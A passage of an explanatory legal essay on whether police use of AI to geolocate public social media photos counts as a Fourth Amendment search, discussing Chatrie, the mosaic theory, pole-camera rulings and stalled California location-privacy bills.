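In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court went further. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained phone locations from Google, including two hours of data for some users. The court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location however brief the period, rejecting the government's argument that two hours was too short to count as a search. It did not decide whether the police's warrant had made the search reasonable.

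The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the decision may effectively end the mosaic theory. That makes sense for phone records, since nobody has to add up days of tracking if two hours are enough to count as a search. But looking at one public post isn't a search, so without some form of mosaic argument, looking at 240 of them wouldn't be either.

*Chatrie* also makes that argument harder to win. The majority reasoned that phone users don't truly share their location with Google, because they don't want a third party to see or use it, but Marta posts her photos for other people to see. Her lawyer could reply that she shared a picture of a canal, not a record of her movements, and that software can now produce that record from her pictures with little effort, long after she posted them. Those were much of the court's concerns about phone records.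 Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could tail him for just as long. Anyone defending the police could ask the same about posts that an officer might have read without the software.

Lower courts have considered a similar problem with cameras. A federal trial judge in Massachusetts found that police had conducted a search when they recorded the outside of a house for eight months from a utility pole, although any passer-by could have seen the same things. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022, but its six judges split evenly on whether the recording was a search. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of rulings after *Carpenter*, argues that courts should look at the kind of information police obtain rather than how long they watched. Under that approach,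 a map of someone's home and habits might deserve protection even if every photo used to make it was public.

For now, police in the US can probably work out where a public post was made without a warrant. The law is less certain for posts that only friends can see. A 2017 article by Brian Mund, quoted in Criminal Legal News, found that courts saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in social media posts, even on password-protected pages. But that was before *Carpenter*, and *Chatrie* compares phone location records to the private photos people keep on a company's servers. A defendant with a small, closed account now has a better argument than in 2017.

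### Rules written for AI geolocation

No statute, regulator's statement or court decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to address AI photo geolocation directly. The EU's AI Act comes close. Since February 2025, it has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, but its list of banned practices does not include working out where people took them. OpenAI's own rules ban monitoring people without their authorisation, and the campaign group Privacy International has made proposals, but neither is law.

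Regulators and legislators have focused on locations that devices record. California's privacy regulator held a hearing on location data in April 2026. Jake Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union prepared *Location Information and the Threat to Civil Rights* (2026) for the hearing. It describes data brokers with records linked to 500 million people's mobile devices and billions of location points a day.

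Three related California bills have also stalled. The one that reprints the CCPA's definitions would have narrowed the exception for public information, so that a business could no longer rely on what Marta's friends reveal about her. A committee held it back on 13 August 2026. On the same day, a committee held back a bill on precise geolocation, according to LegiScan's *CA AB322* (2025). A broader location privacy bill had failed in February, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1355*. The precise geolocation bill would have added a section to the CCPA, where the existing definition applies. Even if it had passed, then, a court would probably still have had to decide whether a guess from a photo is "derived from a device".
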